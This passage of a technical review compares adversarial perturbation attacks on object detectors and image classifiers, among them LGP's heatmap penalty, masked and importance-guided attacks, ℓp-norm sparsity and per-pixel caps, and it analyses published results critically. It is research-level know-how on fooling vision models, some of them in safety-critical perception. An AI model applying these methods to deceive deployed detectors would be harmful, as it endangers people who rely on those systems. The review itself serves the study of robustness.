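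$$L=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_{\text{shape}}+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_{\text{location}}+\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_{\text{class}}$$

Earlier researchers found that the gradients of classification and box-position losses can conflict. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that giving the losses a shared aim, hiding the object, reduces this conflict. In their ablation, which adds the parts of the method one at a time, the class loss alone left Faster R-CNN with an mAP50 of 10.2%. Adding the shape loss reduced this to 4.4%, and then adding the location loss reduced it to 2.4%.

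### The heatmap penalty

LGP controls position with a weight H for every pixel, which sets how much a change there costs. Let (x_c, y_c) be the centre of a true box with width w and height h. Within a region 1.5 times as wide and as high as the box, the weight grows with distance from the centre:

$$H(x,y)=\begin{cases}\eta\,\sqrt{\dfrac{(x-x_c)^2+(y-y_c)^2}{w^2+h^2}} & \text{inside the enlarged region}\\[2ex] 1 & \text{outside}\end{cases}$$

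The paper gives no value for the scale factor η. It also prints η in front of both cases, which would make the outside weight η instead of 1. The two readings agree when η = 1.

A box of 40 × 30 pixels has a diagonal of √(40² + 30²) = 50, and its enlarged region measures 60 × 45.

| Pixel | Distance from centre | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the box | 0 | 0 |
| Middle of the right-hand side | 20 | 0.4η |
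| Corner of the box | 25 | 0.5η |
| Corner of the enlarged region | 37.5 | 0.75η |
| Anywhere outside the region | – | 1 |

These weights rise linearly with distance, then jump to 1 at the edge of the region. The paper calls them Gaussian, but the formula contains no Gaussian function.

If δ is the perturbation and d(·) applies the smooth ℓ1 function to the changes, the penalty is

$$D=d(\delta_{\text{background}})+d(H\odot\delta_{\text{objects}})+0.1\,\lVert H\odot\delta\rVert_2$$

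LGP minimises L + 0.1D. For small changes, the smooth ℓ1 function squares both the change and its weight, so at η = 1 a small change at the corner of the box adds a quarter as much to the D term as the same change on the background. At the exact centre the weight is zero, so even a very large change adds nothing to that term.

This is a soft limit, and LGP sets no maximum ε on the change to each pixel. The attack can still change the background if the gain outweighs the penalty. The weights also follow the box rather than the object's outline, so the pixels penalized least in the box around a bicycle may show the road through its frame.

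After each iteration, a component called the Adaptor checks which objects the attack has hidden, meaning that their tracked boxes now count as background. Only the regions for the remaining objects keep their reduced weight. The weight returns to 1 everywhere else, so further changes to a hidden car are penalized as heavily as changes to the road. The attack stops when no objects remain or it reaches the maximum number of iterations.

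Li, Xu and colleagues name as forerunners SAPF, which has a separate position variable, and SSAH, which has a frequency limit. They object that both rely on the network's own attention to determine where changes go. They describe LGP as the first attack to control magnitude, position and distribution using a detector's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had already confined a detector attack to a mask, but they fixed the mask before computing the perturbation.

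### Tests on sixteen detectors

Li, Xu and colleagues published LGP in a remote-sensing journal in June 2024. They attacked eight detectors on COCO and eight on DOTA, a dataset of aerial images, normally with 50 iterations. They used the same settings for every detector, except that ζ differed between the two datasets.

On COCO, the attack lowered the detectors' mAP50 from 47.6–60.7% to 0.8–12.3%. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest score under attack, and Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, had the highest. On DOTA, mAP50 fell from 74.7–86.5% to 4.0–23.1%, with three two-stage detectors staying above 20%. For one of them, RoI Transformer, selecting 50 boxes per object by overlap instead of five lowered its mAP50 from 20.8% to 9.0%.

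The comparison with other attacks used three image-quality measures. IW-SSIM is a version of SSIM that gives more weight to informative areas. It is reported here as a distance, so lower is better. PSNR-B is PSNR with a deduction for blocky artefacts, and higher is better. For FID, lower is better. The PGD version in the tables attacks the predicted box positions.

Faster R-CNN on COCO, with a clean mAP50 of 51.0%:

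| Attack | Budget | mAP50 | FID | IW-SSIM distance | PSNR-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 | 2.4% | 5.12 | 1.54 | 34.4 |
| DAG | 8 | 3.3% | 4.56 | 0.95 | 40.0 |
| CWA | 8 | 7.7% | 8.49 | 1.64 | 35.3 |
| TOG | 16 | 3.3% | 1.70 | 0.40 | 39.2 |
| LGP, 50 iterations | none | 1.5% | 1.96 | 0.52 | 40.7 |
| LGP, 150 iterations | none | 1.5% | 1.00 | 0.18 | 43.6 |

Oriented R-CNN on DOTA, with a clean mAP50 of 83.3%:

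| Attack | Budget | mAP50 | FID | IW-SSIM distance | PSNR-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 | 10.0% | 4.26 | 1.92 | 35.2 |
| DAG | 8 | 4.5% | 1.04 | 0.58 | 45.2 |
| RAP | not given | 9.5% | 1.44 | 1.13 | 39.4 |
| CWA | 8 | 9.4% | 1.53 | 1.53 | 39.4 |
| TOG | 16 | 12.9% | 0.65 | 0.49 | 40.5 |
| LGP, 50 iterations | none | 4.0% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 47.3 |
| LGP, 150 iterations | none | 5.2% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 50.6 |

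On Oriented R-CNN, LGP scores best on every measure, although DAG is nearly as strong. On Faster R-CNN, TOG has a better FID and IW-SSIM than LGP does with the default 50 iterations, but LGP overtakes TOG with 150. TOG had twice the budget of the other clipped attacks but evidently left much of it unused, since its PSNR-B is well above PGD's.

On RepPoints, a one-stage detector, TOG scored better than LGP on FID and IW-SSIM even when LGP ran for 150 iterations (1.5 and 0.39 for TOG, 2.17 and 0.53 for LGP). CWA was the strongest attack, with an mAP50 of 2.4% compared with 3.0% for the longer LGP run. LGP was also slow on this detector, taking 21 seconds per image with 50 iterations and 47 with 150, while TOG took three.

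The paper also lists an mAP50 of 10.5% for RAP on Faster R-CNN, copied from RAP's paper. The detector tested there scored 59.5% on clean images rather than 51.0%, so the figure is not directly comparable.

Results at similar image quality are more informative. Li, Xu and colleagues ran PGD on Faster R-CNN with several budgets. PGD reduced mAP50 to 14.3% at a PSNR-B of 42.0 and to 8.0% at 39.4, while LGP reduced it to 1.5% at 40.7. The gap was much wider on Oriented R-CNN, where PGD left an mAP50 of 50.7% at a PSNR-B of 47.6 and LGP left 4.0% at 47.3. LGP is clearly more efficient than PGD, but the two also differ in their losses, targets and update steps, so these results do not show how much the heatmap contributed.

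To test transfer attacks, Li, Xu and colleagues computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN, kept PSNR-B near 40, and applied them to four other detectors. LGP was stronger than DAG on one and slightly weaker on the other three. Combining LGP perturbations from three versions of Faster R-CNN worked much better, reducing mAP to between 3.8% and 17.5% on detectors that had scored 54% to 61% on clean images.

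### What the object-level control contributed

A simple alternative to the heatmap is a hard mask that removes every change outside the objects. On Oriented R-CNN, this mask raised mAP50 from 10.0% to 54.4% under PGD and from 4.0% to 19.0% under LGP. PGD kept 39% of its effect, and LGP kept 81%.

The PGD result differs from what Luo, Boix and colleagues found for classifiers, where the part of a perturbation on the object did almost as much damage as the whole. Detectors may respond more than classifiers to changes around an object, and aerial photographs contain many tiny objects that leave little room inside a mask. Li, Xu and colleagues say a mask can destroy learned perturbations, which suggests they computed the perturbations without a mask and applied it afterwards. An attack that takes the mask into account from the start might lose less of its effect.

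LGP's smaller loss is the best numerical evidence that the heatmap moves the effective changes onto objects. Otherwise, the paper mainly demonstrates control by showing pictures of perturbations rather than by measuring how much of each one falls inside the boxes. It does show that the size of the discounted region can be used to adjust the attack, since larger regions gave stronger attacks and lower image quality.

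The ablation shows the cost of the heatmap more directly. Every version in this table uses all three attack losses.

| Penalty | Faster R-CNN: mAP50 | FID | Oriented R-CNN: mAP50 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every pixel | 2.8% | 1.12 | 11.5% | 0.177 |
| With the heatmap | 1.8% | 1.57 | 5.7% | 0.195 |
| With the heatmap and its updates | 1.5% | 1.96 | 4.0% | 0.268 |

Each addition made the attack stronger and the images worse, as a reduced penalty should. At η = 1, the heatmap never raises the penalty for a change above the background rate, so it loosens the overall penalty as well as directing changes towards objects. The ablation does not separate these two effects, because it does not include a uniform penalty lowered until the FID matched. The stronger results could therefore come partly, or even mostly, from larger perturbations.

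LGP's selection of which proposals to attack improved both attack strength and image quality. When LGP attacked all the raw proposals instead, mAP50 on Faster R-CNN rose from 1.5% to 3.1% and FID worsened from 1.96 to 2.18. Oriented R-CNN showed the same pattern. Part of LGP's efficiency thus comes from choosing which predictions to attack, separately from choosing which pixels to change.

In another test, Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the whole object-level limit with TOG-style clipping. This gave an mAP50 of 1.1% and a PSNR-B of 42.3, compared with 1.5% and 40.7 for standard LGP, apparently on Faster R-CNN. Without object-level control, the attack was stronger and its images were closer to the originals by PSNR-B. This counts against the idea that keeping changes near objects makes an attack more efficient, though it is only one test, with no FID or IW-SSIM results and no stated clipping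 budget.

Li, Xu and colleagues present this result as a way to make LGP more powerful, reasoning that a larger area allows a stronger attack. They write that their main purposes were "not to design a more powerful and imperceptible white-box attack", and distinguish controllability from imperceptibility. They consider perturbations attached to objects more useful in videos and real scenes, where the surroundings change. This aim is reasonable, but the experiments used still images. They also promote LGP's strength and imperceptibility compared with the other attacks, but their own tests give little evidence that the heatmap is responsible for either.

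### Later attacks that follow the objects

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, built a hard mask into every step. Their attack runs the detector on the current image, adds up the boxes it still finds to make a mask M, and multiplies the gradient of the detector's loss by that mask:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i+\lambda\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\odot M(x_i)$$

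Here λ is the step size. An object that disappears from the output also disappears from the mask, much as LGP no longer reduces the penalty for objects once they are hidden. But LGP's penalty can then shrink the changes already made to that object, while this attack leaves them in place. Because M is a sum, a pixel inside two overlapping boxes changes twice as much as it would in one box with the same gradient.

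The limit on magnitude still covers the whole image. The attack can stop when 1 minus the correlation between the original and attacked pixel values reaches a chosen level, or when it has hidden enough objects. Correlation ignores uniform shifts, so making every pixel slightly brighter would count as no distortion. Pham and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% in white-box attacks and 98% in black-box ones. An attack that works within a strict mask from the start can therefore still succeed, but these rates are maximums and don't show what the mask contributed.

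Other recent attacks alter objects or their surroundings more openly. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes replacing the pixels of detected objects with plausible background, so the edited frame shows no obvious tampering. This gives precise control over position, but the object may vanish for human viewers too. *Attack Anything* (2024) hides objects by replacing only the background, the opposite of LGP's approach.

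*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits a vehicle's whole appearance, partly because detectors generally resist tiny pixel changes better than classifiers do. LGP's results show that this resistance offers little protection when the attacker has the detector's gradients and can edit the image file. Research on defences still largely uses the older definition of an attack, as a search within a set of permitted perturbations of the whole image. *LipSSD* (2026), which develops a more robust detector, is one example.

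In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) pose the most direct challenge to LGP's choice of region. For each detection, they found a minimal sufficient set, a small group of pixels that still produces the detection when a neutral value replaces all the others. On COCO, 62.45% of these sets were at least partly outside the detected box.

That percentage does not show how far outside the box the sets extend, because a single pixel over the edge is enough to count. An image can also have several minimal sets. The researchers therefore blurred, shifted or otherwise changed only the part of a set inside the box, or only the part outside it. Each test used one step with no optimisation.

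| Detector | Part changed | Detections removed | Average area changed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Inside the box | 7.8% | 3,001 pixels |
| YOLO | Outside the box | 3.3% | 948 pixels |
| RT-DETR | Inside the box | 0.10% | 163 pixels |
| RT-DETR | Outside the box | 0.07% | 38 pixels |

Changes inside the box worked more often, which supports LGP's focus on objects. Changes outside it sometimes worked too, and those successes needed much less area. The areas come only from successful attacks, possibly on different images, so they do not prove that changing a pixel outside the box has more effect than changing one inside. LGP's enlarged region covers 2.25 times the area of the box, so it would include some of these outside pixels, but its weights still penalise changes at the centre least, whether or not the detector relies on the centre.

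Navaratnarajah and colleagues use the minimal sets to guide their own attack, BlackCAtt, which needs only the detector's boxes and labels. One version picks the most important points in a set and builds a mask from true Gaussian curves around them:

$$P(u)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert u-p_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big),\qquad x'=x+\delta\odot P$$

Here u is a pixel's position, p_i is one of the k chosen points, α_i is that point's importance and σ_i sets the width of the curve. Changes are largest at the points that matter most to the detector, wherever they lie. LGP's heatmap instead uses only the position and size of the box.

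If the detector's confidence scores are also available, BlackCAtt can restrict other attacks to these pixels, which it finds by testing which pixels the detector uses rather than assuming that they lie inside the box. Restricting Square Attack, a black-box random search, in this way reduced the share of changed values from 98.7% to 7.2% with a similar success rate.

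## How a fixed budget is shared out across the image, 2026

The tests of LGP do not show whether moving changes onto objects helps an attack, because the heatmap also let the perturbations grow. A cleaner test keeps the set of permitted perturbations the same and alters only where the attack tends to concentrate its changes. Shirian and Vadaei (2026) ran such a test on image classifiers in *Don't Waste the Noise*.

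### The same limits with a different preference

Every attack in their main comparison had to respect three limits:

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\lvert\delta_i\rvert\le b,\qquad \lvert\delta_i\rvert\le E_i,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^D$$

D is the number of colour values in the image. The budget b is 4/255, so the average change may be at most four brightness steps. E_i caps the change at each pixel. Shirian and Vadaei drew these caps at random, with a mean of 12/255 and a standard deviation of 2/255, and used the same caps for every attack.

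With a fixed budget for the whole image, an attack that changes one pixel less can change others more, whereas an ordinary ℓ∞ limit caps each pixel separately. The attack can change every value by about four steps, or change a third of the values by about twelve and leave the rest alone.

The new attack computes an importance map M before it starts, to guide this choice. It takes the gradient of the true class's score on the clean image, averages the gradient's absolute value over each pixel's three colour channels, trims the extremes and scales the map to a mean of 1. The map stays fixed during the attack and, unlike a saliency mask, lets every pixel change.

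The attack then maximises the usual loss plus a reward R:

$$J=J_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda R,\qquad R=\frac{1}{Db}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(M_i-1)\,\lvert\delta_i\rvert$$

λ sets the strength of the preference. (The attack uses a smooth approximation of the absolute value, which has a gradient at zero.) Each iteration takes a sign step, much like PGD, and then brings the perturbation back within the three limits.

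The reward is "centred" because it subtracts the map's mean. Suppose an image has four values with importance 2.2, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, and the budget allows an average change of four steps per value, or 16 in total.

| Changes, in steps | Total | Centred reward (M − 1) | Uncentred reward (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12, 4, 0, 0 | 16 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
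| 0, 0, 4, 12 | 16 | −0.65 | 0.35 |

The centred reward for an evenly spread change of any size is zero, because the four values of M − 1 add up to zero. If the formula uses M instead of M − 1, doubling the change doubles the reward.

The uncentred reward equals the centred one plus the share of the budget spent, so both rank ways of spending the full budget in the same order. During the attack, however, the centred reward pushes the first value away from zero and the last two towards it, which frees budget for more important places. The uncentred reward pushes all four away from zero, so the sign step can move the least important value as far as the most important one.

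### Higher success, and a ceiling of 30%

Shirian and Vadaei tested ten adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared their attack with PMA, which targets the gap between class probabilities, and with two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. All attacks ran for 50 steps, without restarts, on the same correctly classified images. They chose λ for each dataset using 100 separate images.

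The new attack beat the best of these baselines on every model, by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points. The table gives averages for each dataset. The "top tenth" is the 10% of pixels with the highest importance.

| Dataset | Success, best baseline | Success, new attack | Change in the top tenth, baselines | Change in the top tenth, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.4% | 20.3% | 10.8–11.0% | 28.2% |
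| CIFAR-100 | 28.2% | 33.8% | 11.1–11.2% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 31.6% | 44.5% | 10.7–10.9% | 20.3% |

On individual models, the baselines put 10.6% to 11.3% of the change in the top tenth, barely more than the 10% an even spread would put there. The new attack put 19.2% to 30.4% there.

Those figures are higher than they look, because the caps prevent a tenth of the pixels from holding much more. With a uniform cap of 12/255 and a fully spent budget, the largest possible share is

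$$\frac{0.1\,D\times 12/255}{D\times 4/255}=30\%$$

The attack slightly exceeded this ceiling on one CIFAR-10 model, reaching 30.36%. This was possible because the random caps are above 12/255 at some pixels and because the attack used an average of only 3.91 steps per value on CIFAR-10 instead of 4. So on that dataset it filled the most important pixels nearly to their caps. On ImageNet it moved only about halfway from an even spread to the ceiling, yet its success rate rose the most there, so a larger shift towards important pixels does not guarantee a larger gain.

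### How much of the gain comes from importance

The new attack differs from the baselines in both its optimiser and its preference, so removing only the reward tests the preference better than comparing the attack with the baselines. Shirian and Vadaei did this on one model per dataset, with 1,000 images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 500 for ImageNet. They also tried a random map, which shuffles the importance values between pixels, and an inverted map, which favours the least important pixels.

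| Version | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-100 | Success, ImageNet | Change in the top tenth, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% | 10.7% |
| Uncentred reward | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 10.3% |
| Random map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 13.7% |
| Inverted map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Smoothed map | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| Full method | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% | 29.1% |

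The reward raised success by 9.4 to 14.0 points with everything else unchanged. But a random map, which contains no information about the picture, produced 31% to 43% of that gain. On CIFAR-10, even favouring the least important pixels worked better than having no preference. Part of the benefit therefore comes from making the perturbation uneven, whichever pixels it favours.

This would be surprising in a linear model, where moving budget between randomly chosen pixels leaves the total effect unchanged on average, because the pixels that gain budget are no more important than those that lose it. The benefit probably comes from an easier search. The attack starts from random noise, and any centred map shrinks that noise at the pixels it rates below average. An uncentred reward instead pushes each value further in its current direction, which may preserve the random signs of the starting point.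 That would fit its poor results, though the experiments do not isolate this cause.

The real map still outperforms a random one by 5.4 to 9.7 points, so importance matters too. Smoothing the map keeps most of this gain, which suggests that the attack needs to target only roughly the right areas, not the exact pixels.

A stronger preference helps only up to a point. Shirian and Vadaei varied λ on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

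| λ | Success, CIFAR-10 | Top tenth, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNet | Top tenth, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 10.7% | 24.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 24.3% | 32.6% | 16.4% |
| 0.2 | 20.3% | 26.6% | 36.8% | 19.0% |
| 0.35 | 20.6% | 28.2% | 40.8% | 21.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.6% | 29.1% | 41.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.75 | 16.9% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 14.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% | 25.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate falls after λ = 0.35, even though the share of the budget going to the top tenth of pixels keeps rising. The map describes the clean image, but the gradients change as the attack proceeds, so a strong preference may keep the budget on pixels that no longer matter most. The main ImageNet tests used λ = 0.2, which the researchers had fixed beforehand, so the method can probably do better there than in the headline results.

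The reward also worked with other losses, raising success by 6.2 to 17.2 points across four losses and three datasets. Replacing the random caps with a uniform cap of 12/255 did not change the success rate on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Removing one attack step to offset the extra gradient computation did not change it either.

### The visual cost of concentration

If the total change is fixed, concentrating it on fewer values increases the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. If every value changes by four steps, the root-mean-square change is 4. If a third of the values change by twelve steps, it is 6.9, which lowers PSNR by 4.8 dB. The perceptual measures in Shirian and Vadaei's tests also worsened.

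| Dataset | Attack | Largest change, in steps | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baselines | 10.8–11.9 | 0.0022–0.0026 | 0.980–0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | New attack | 16.8 | 0.0030 | 0.955 |
| ImageNet | Baselines | 11.5–13.7 | 0.042 | 0.946–0.950 |
| ImageNet | New attack | 16.9 | 0.051 | 0.937 |

The scores were also worse when the researchers compared only images on which both attacks succeeded. The differences are modest, and the researchers did not test human viewers, so it is unclear whether people would notice them. By these measures, though, controlling the distribution made the attack stronger and its changes more visible.

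### A specialised attack does better

APGD and PMA, as used here, come from work on ℓ∞ limits, where there is no shared budget to divide. Other attacks suit a shared budget better. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, designed ℓ1-APGD for a limit on the total change, and it differs from ordinary PGD in three ways:

- It projects onto the ℓ1 limit and the valid image range together. Earlier attacks applied the ℓ1 limit and then clipped the image. If they gave an increase of 0.5 to a value already at 0.9, clipping wasted 0.4 of the budget.
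- Each step changes only the values with the largest gradients. The attack begins with a fifth of all values and then usually narrows its steps, based on how many values the best perturbation so far has changed.
- In its stronger version, the attack spends 30% of its steps with three times the real budget and 30% with twice the budget. It uses the last 40% to refine the result within the real limit.

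Shirian and Vadaei adapted ℓ1-APGD to their capped setting, along with FMN, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. These are the success rates on one model per dataset.

| Dataset | ℓ1-APGD | FMN | Importance-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.6% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% |
| ImageNet | 69.0% | 16.5% | 36.0% |

ℓ1-APGD was far ahead on all three models without an importance map. It decides which values to change from the current gradient, so it can adjust its choice as the attack proceeds. This suggests that much of the importance map's benefit lay in making up for a weakness of sign steps, which treat all values alike. Shirian and Vadaei accept that the adapted ℓ1-APGD remains stronger and present the map as an improvement to the attacks in their main comparison.

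In a test without caps on the CIFAR-10 model, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 84.0% of images with a total budget of 12. The importance-guided attack succeeded on 18.0%, with a larger total budget of 48.2 (4/255 per value). Every perturbation available to ℓ1-APGD was also available to the guided attack, so its optimiser missed a successful perturbation on at least 66% of the images.

### The norm as a rule for sharing out change

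The choice of norm already influences how an attack divides its change. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the most effective perturbation under an ℓp limit with p above 1 has

$$\lvert\delta_i\rvert\propto\lvert w_i\rvert^{1/(p-1)}$$

as long as no value reaches the end of the brightness range. With weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the four values receive these shares of the total change:

| Limit | Weight 4 | Weight 3 | Weight 2 | Weight 1 |
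|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| ℓ2 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| ℓ1.5 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| ℓ1.25 | 72% | 23% | 5% | 0.3% |
| ℓ1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Researchers mostly use ℓp norms with p = 1, 2 or ∞. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 to find which norm produces perturbations that are both sparse and smooth. They looked at these two properties because earlier work had linked both to perceptual quality.

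They did not count changed values to measure sparsity, because a count treats a negligible change like a large one. One of their two measures was the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. The other was Hoyer's measure:

$$S_{\text{Hoyer}}=\frac{\sqrt N-\lVert\delta\rVert_1/\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt N-1}$$

Here N is the number of values. Both measures are 0 when all values change equally, and they rise as the change is concentrated in fewer values. When four values change by 12, 4, 0 and 0, the Gini index is 0.63 and Hoyer's measure is 0.74.

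They introduced three measures of smoothness. The first blurs the perturbation and the second removes its high-frequency components, each at several strengths, and both record how much the perturbation changes. The third predicts each value from the slopes at neighbouring pixels and records the error. A smooth perturbation changes little under the first two and has a small error under the third.

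Eilers and colleagues ran the attacks on nine classifiers and four datasets, with both ordinary and adversarial training. They used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and, for higher p, an adaptive version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, the method behind SAIF. Because the same budget means something different for each p, they raised ε for each norm until the model's accuracy fell to a third of its clean value, so that all the attacks were about equally damaging.

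Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity was highest near p = 1.3 instead of at p = 1, and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. To find the best compromise, the researchers scaled every measure from 0 to 1 and looked for the p whose lowest score was highest. This p was usually between 1.3 and 1.5. It was close to 1.3 for convolutional networks, and more varied and generally higher for transformers.

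The peak in sparsity may be partly due to the change of algorithm. ℓ1-APGD changed more values on most models than the Frank–Wolfe attack did at p = 1.01, although the two limits are almost identical. The smoothness measures also depend on the size of the changes, so halving every change makes the same pattern score as smoother. A higher p tends to allow a perturbation with a smaller ℓ2 norm for the same damage, so some of the rise in smoothness could come from smaller changes.

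Eilers and colleagues show how to make a perturbation fairly sparse and fairly smooth, but not that people are less likely to notice it. They did not test perceptual quality with viewers or with measures such as LPIPS.

### Limiting the largest changes

If concentrating the budget makes an attack stronger, forbidding large changes should weaken it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested this in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* by fixing the total ℓ1 budget and gradually tightening the cap on the change to each value, from no cap down to 2/255. They used ℓ1-APGD, FMN and SLIDE, an older ℓ1 attack.

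On models without adversarial training, attacks could be capped with little loss of success. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, some cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. At the tightest such cap, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate, and its largest change fell by 80%.

The researchers measured spread by effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which is the square of the ratio in Hoyer's measure. Effective support is 4 for four equal changes and 1.6 for changes of 12, 4, 0 and 0. The median effective support nearly tripled under the selected caps.

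Smaller ℓ1 totals could have made the capped perturbations look more spread out, so Shirian and colleagues also matched the totals. For each successful capped perturbation, they reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that perturbation's ℓ1 total as its budget. With ℓ1-APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median largest change was 4 steps with the cap and about 117 without it. Effective support was 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it. The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of these images, so very different distributions of the same total worked on nearly all of them.

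An attack has to take the cap on how much each pixel value can change into account from the start, because clipping a finished perturbation removes change without letting the attack make up for it elsewhere in the image. On CIFAR-10, FMN perturbations succeeded 3.8% of the time when they were clipped to 16/255 after the attack finished, compared with 91.9% when the attack worked within the cap throughout.

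These results seem to conflict with the benefit of concentration reported in *Don't Waste the Noise*, but the budgets were very different. The total on ImageNet was 20 here, while an average of 4/255 over 150,528 values comes to 2,361. With a cap of 4/255 per value, a budget of 20 fits into 1,275 values, or 0.8% of the image. Even the "spread" perturbations were therefore concentrated in a small fraction of positions.

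The effect of a cap also varied by model. Against two transformers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD kept less than 95% of its success under every tested cap. Such training teaches a model to resist small changes at every pixel, so an attacker with a small total budget may need to change a few pixels by a large amount. But SLIDE kept its success on the ImageNet model with a cap of 4/255, so the result also depends on the attack.

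Some of the retention figures compare a capped attack with a weak uncapped one. On an ImageNet transformer without adversarial training, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. A cap only rules out perturbations, so the uncapped search must have missed some that worked. With a cap of 4/255, the success rate was 67.3%, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but 85% of the 78.8% reached at 32/255.

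*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of how freely an attacker can choose positions on undefended models. The attack changes only pixels on two thin lines that form an X, about 1% of the image, and does not adapt the lines to the picture. It still lowered the accuracy of four CLIP models by 34 to 67 percentage points on 300 photographs. The study compared it with attacks that simulate light and shadow, so the results do not show how much an attack loses by using a fixed X instead of better positions.

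Spreading the ℓ1 budget also improved the perceptual scores. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered ℓ1-APGD's median LPIPS from 0.0155 to 0.0049 and its success rate from 89.4% to 85.5%. For FMN, a cap of 8/255 lowered LPIPS by 38% and success by 1.4 percentage points. LPIPS also fell on the images on which each attack succeeded both with and without the cap. Together with the higher LPIPS in *Don't Waste the Noise*, this suggests that concentrating a fixed budget usually makes the perturbation more visible, at least as scored by a learned measure.

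### Comparing visibility at the same cap or the same success rate

Two attacks with the same ℓ∞ cap can differ greatly in how visible they are. *VeilLens* (2026), a study of privacy risks in photographs, compares two attacks on street scenes, both capped at 8/255. GeoShield changed 99.3% of the pixels and had 7.7 times the LPIPS of a masked PGD attack that changed 61.3%. The paper attributes the gap to the number of changed pixels. That can hardly be the whole reason, because if every changed pixel moved by the full 8/255, the extra pixels would increase the perturbation's ℓ2 norm by only about 27%. GeoShield also used a different loss and ran for 100 steps instead of 20.

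*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies only the update step of seven existing transfer attacks and keeps their ℓ∞ cap of 16/255. Its wrapper, ST, penalises the largest change in the perturbation. ST keeps a second array that builds up where changes stay large and subtracts it from the next step, which pulls those values back from the cap.

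ST reduced LPIPS by an average of 17%, and six of the seven attacks became slightly more successful. MI-FGSM, a version of FGSM with repeated steps and momentum, improved the most. Its LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198, and its success rate rose from 42.9% to 44.2%.

The largest change usually stayed at 16/255 despite the penalty. Dai and colleagues think that fewer values reached this cap, which would alter the distribution without lowering the maximum. ST also made the perturbations smaller overall. MI-FGSM's PSNR rose from 26.9 to 29.5 dB, so its perturbations were about a quarter smaller in ℓ2 norm.

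A lower cap would also shorten the perturbations, so Dai and colleagues ran MI-FGSM with and without ST at caps from 2/255 to 32/255. At the same success rate, quality scores were better with ST, so ST does more than weaken the attack.

They argue that researchers should compare visibility at equal success rates. At 16/255, plain PGD had a lower LPIPS than the other six attacks but succeeded on only 32% of images. When stronger attacks used smaller budgets to reach the same 32%, their quality scores were better than PGD's.

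The perceptual results in *Don't Waste the Noise* need the same kind of comparison. The importance-guided attack had worse perceptual scores than its baselines at the same budget, but it succeeded more often. With a smaller budget, it might match the baselines' success rate with equal or better image quality. Shirian and Vadaei tested only one budget, so their results don't show whether it would.
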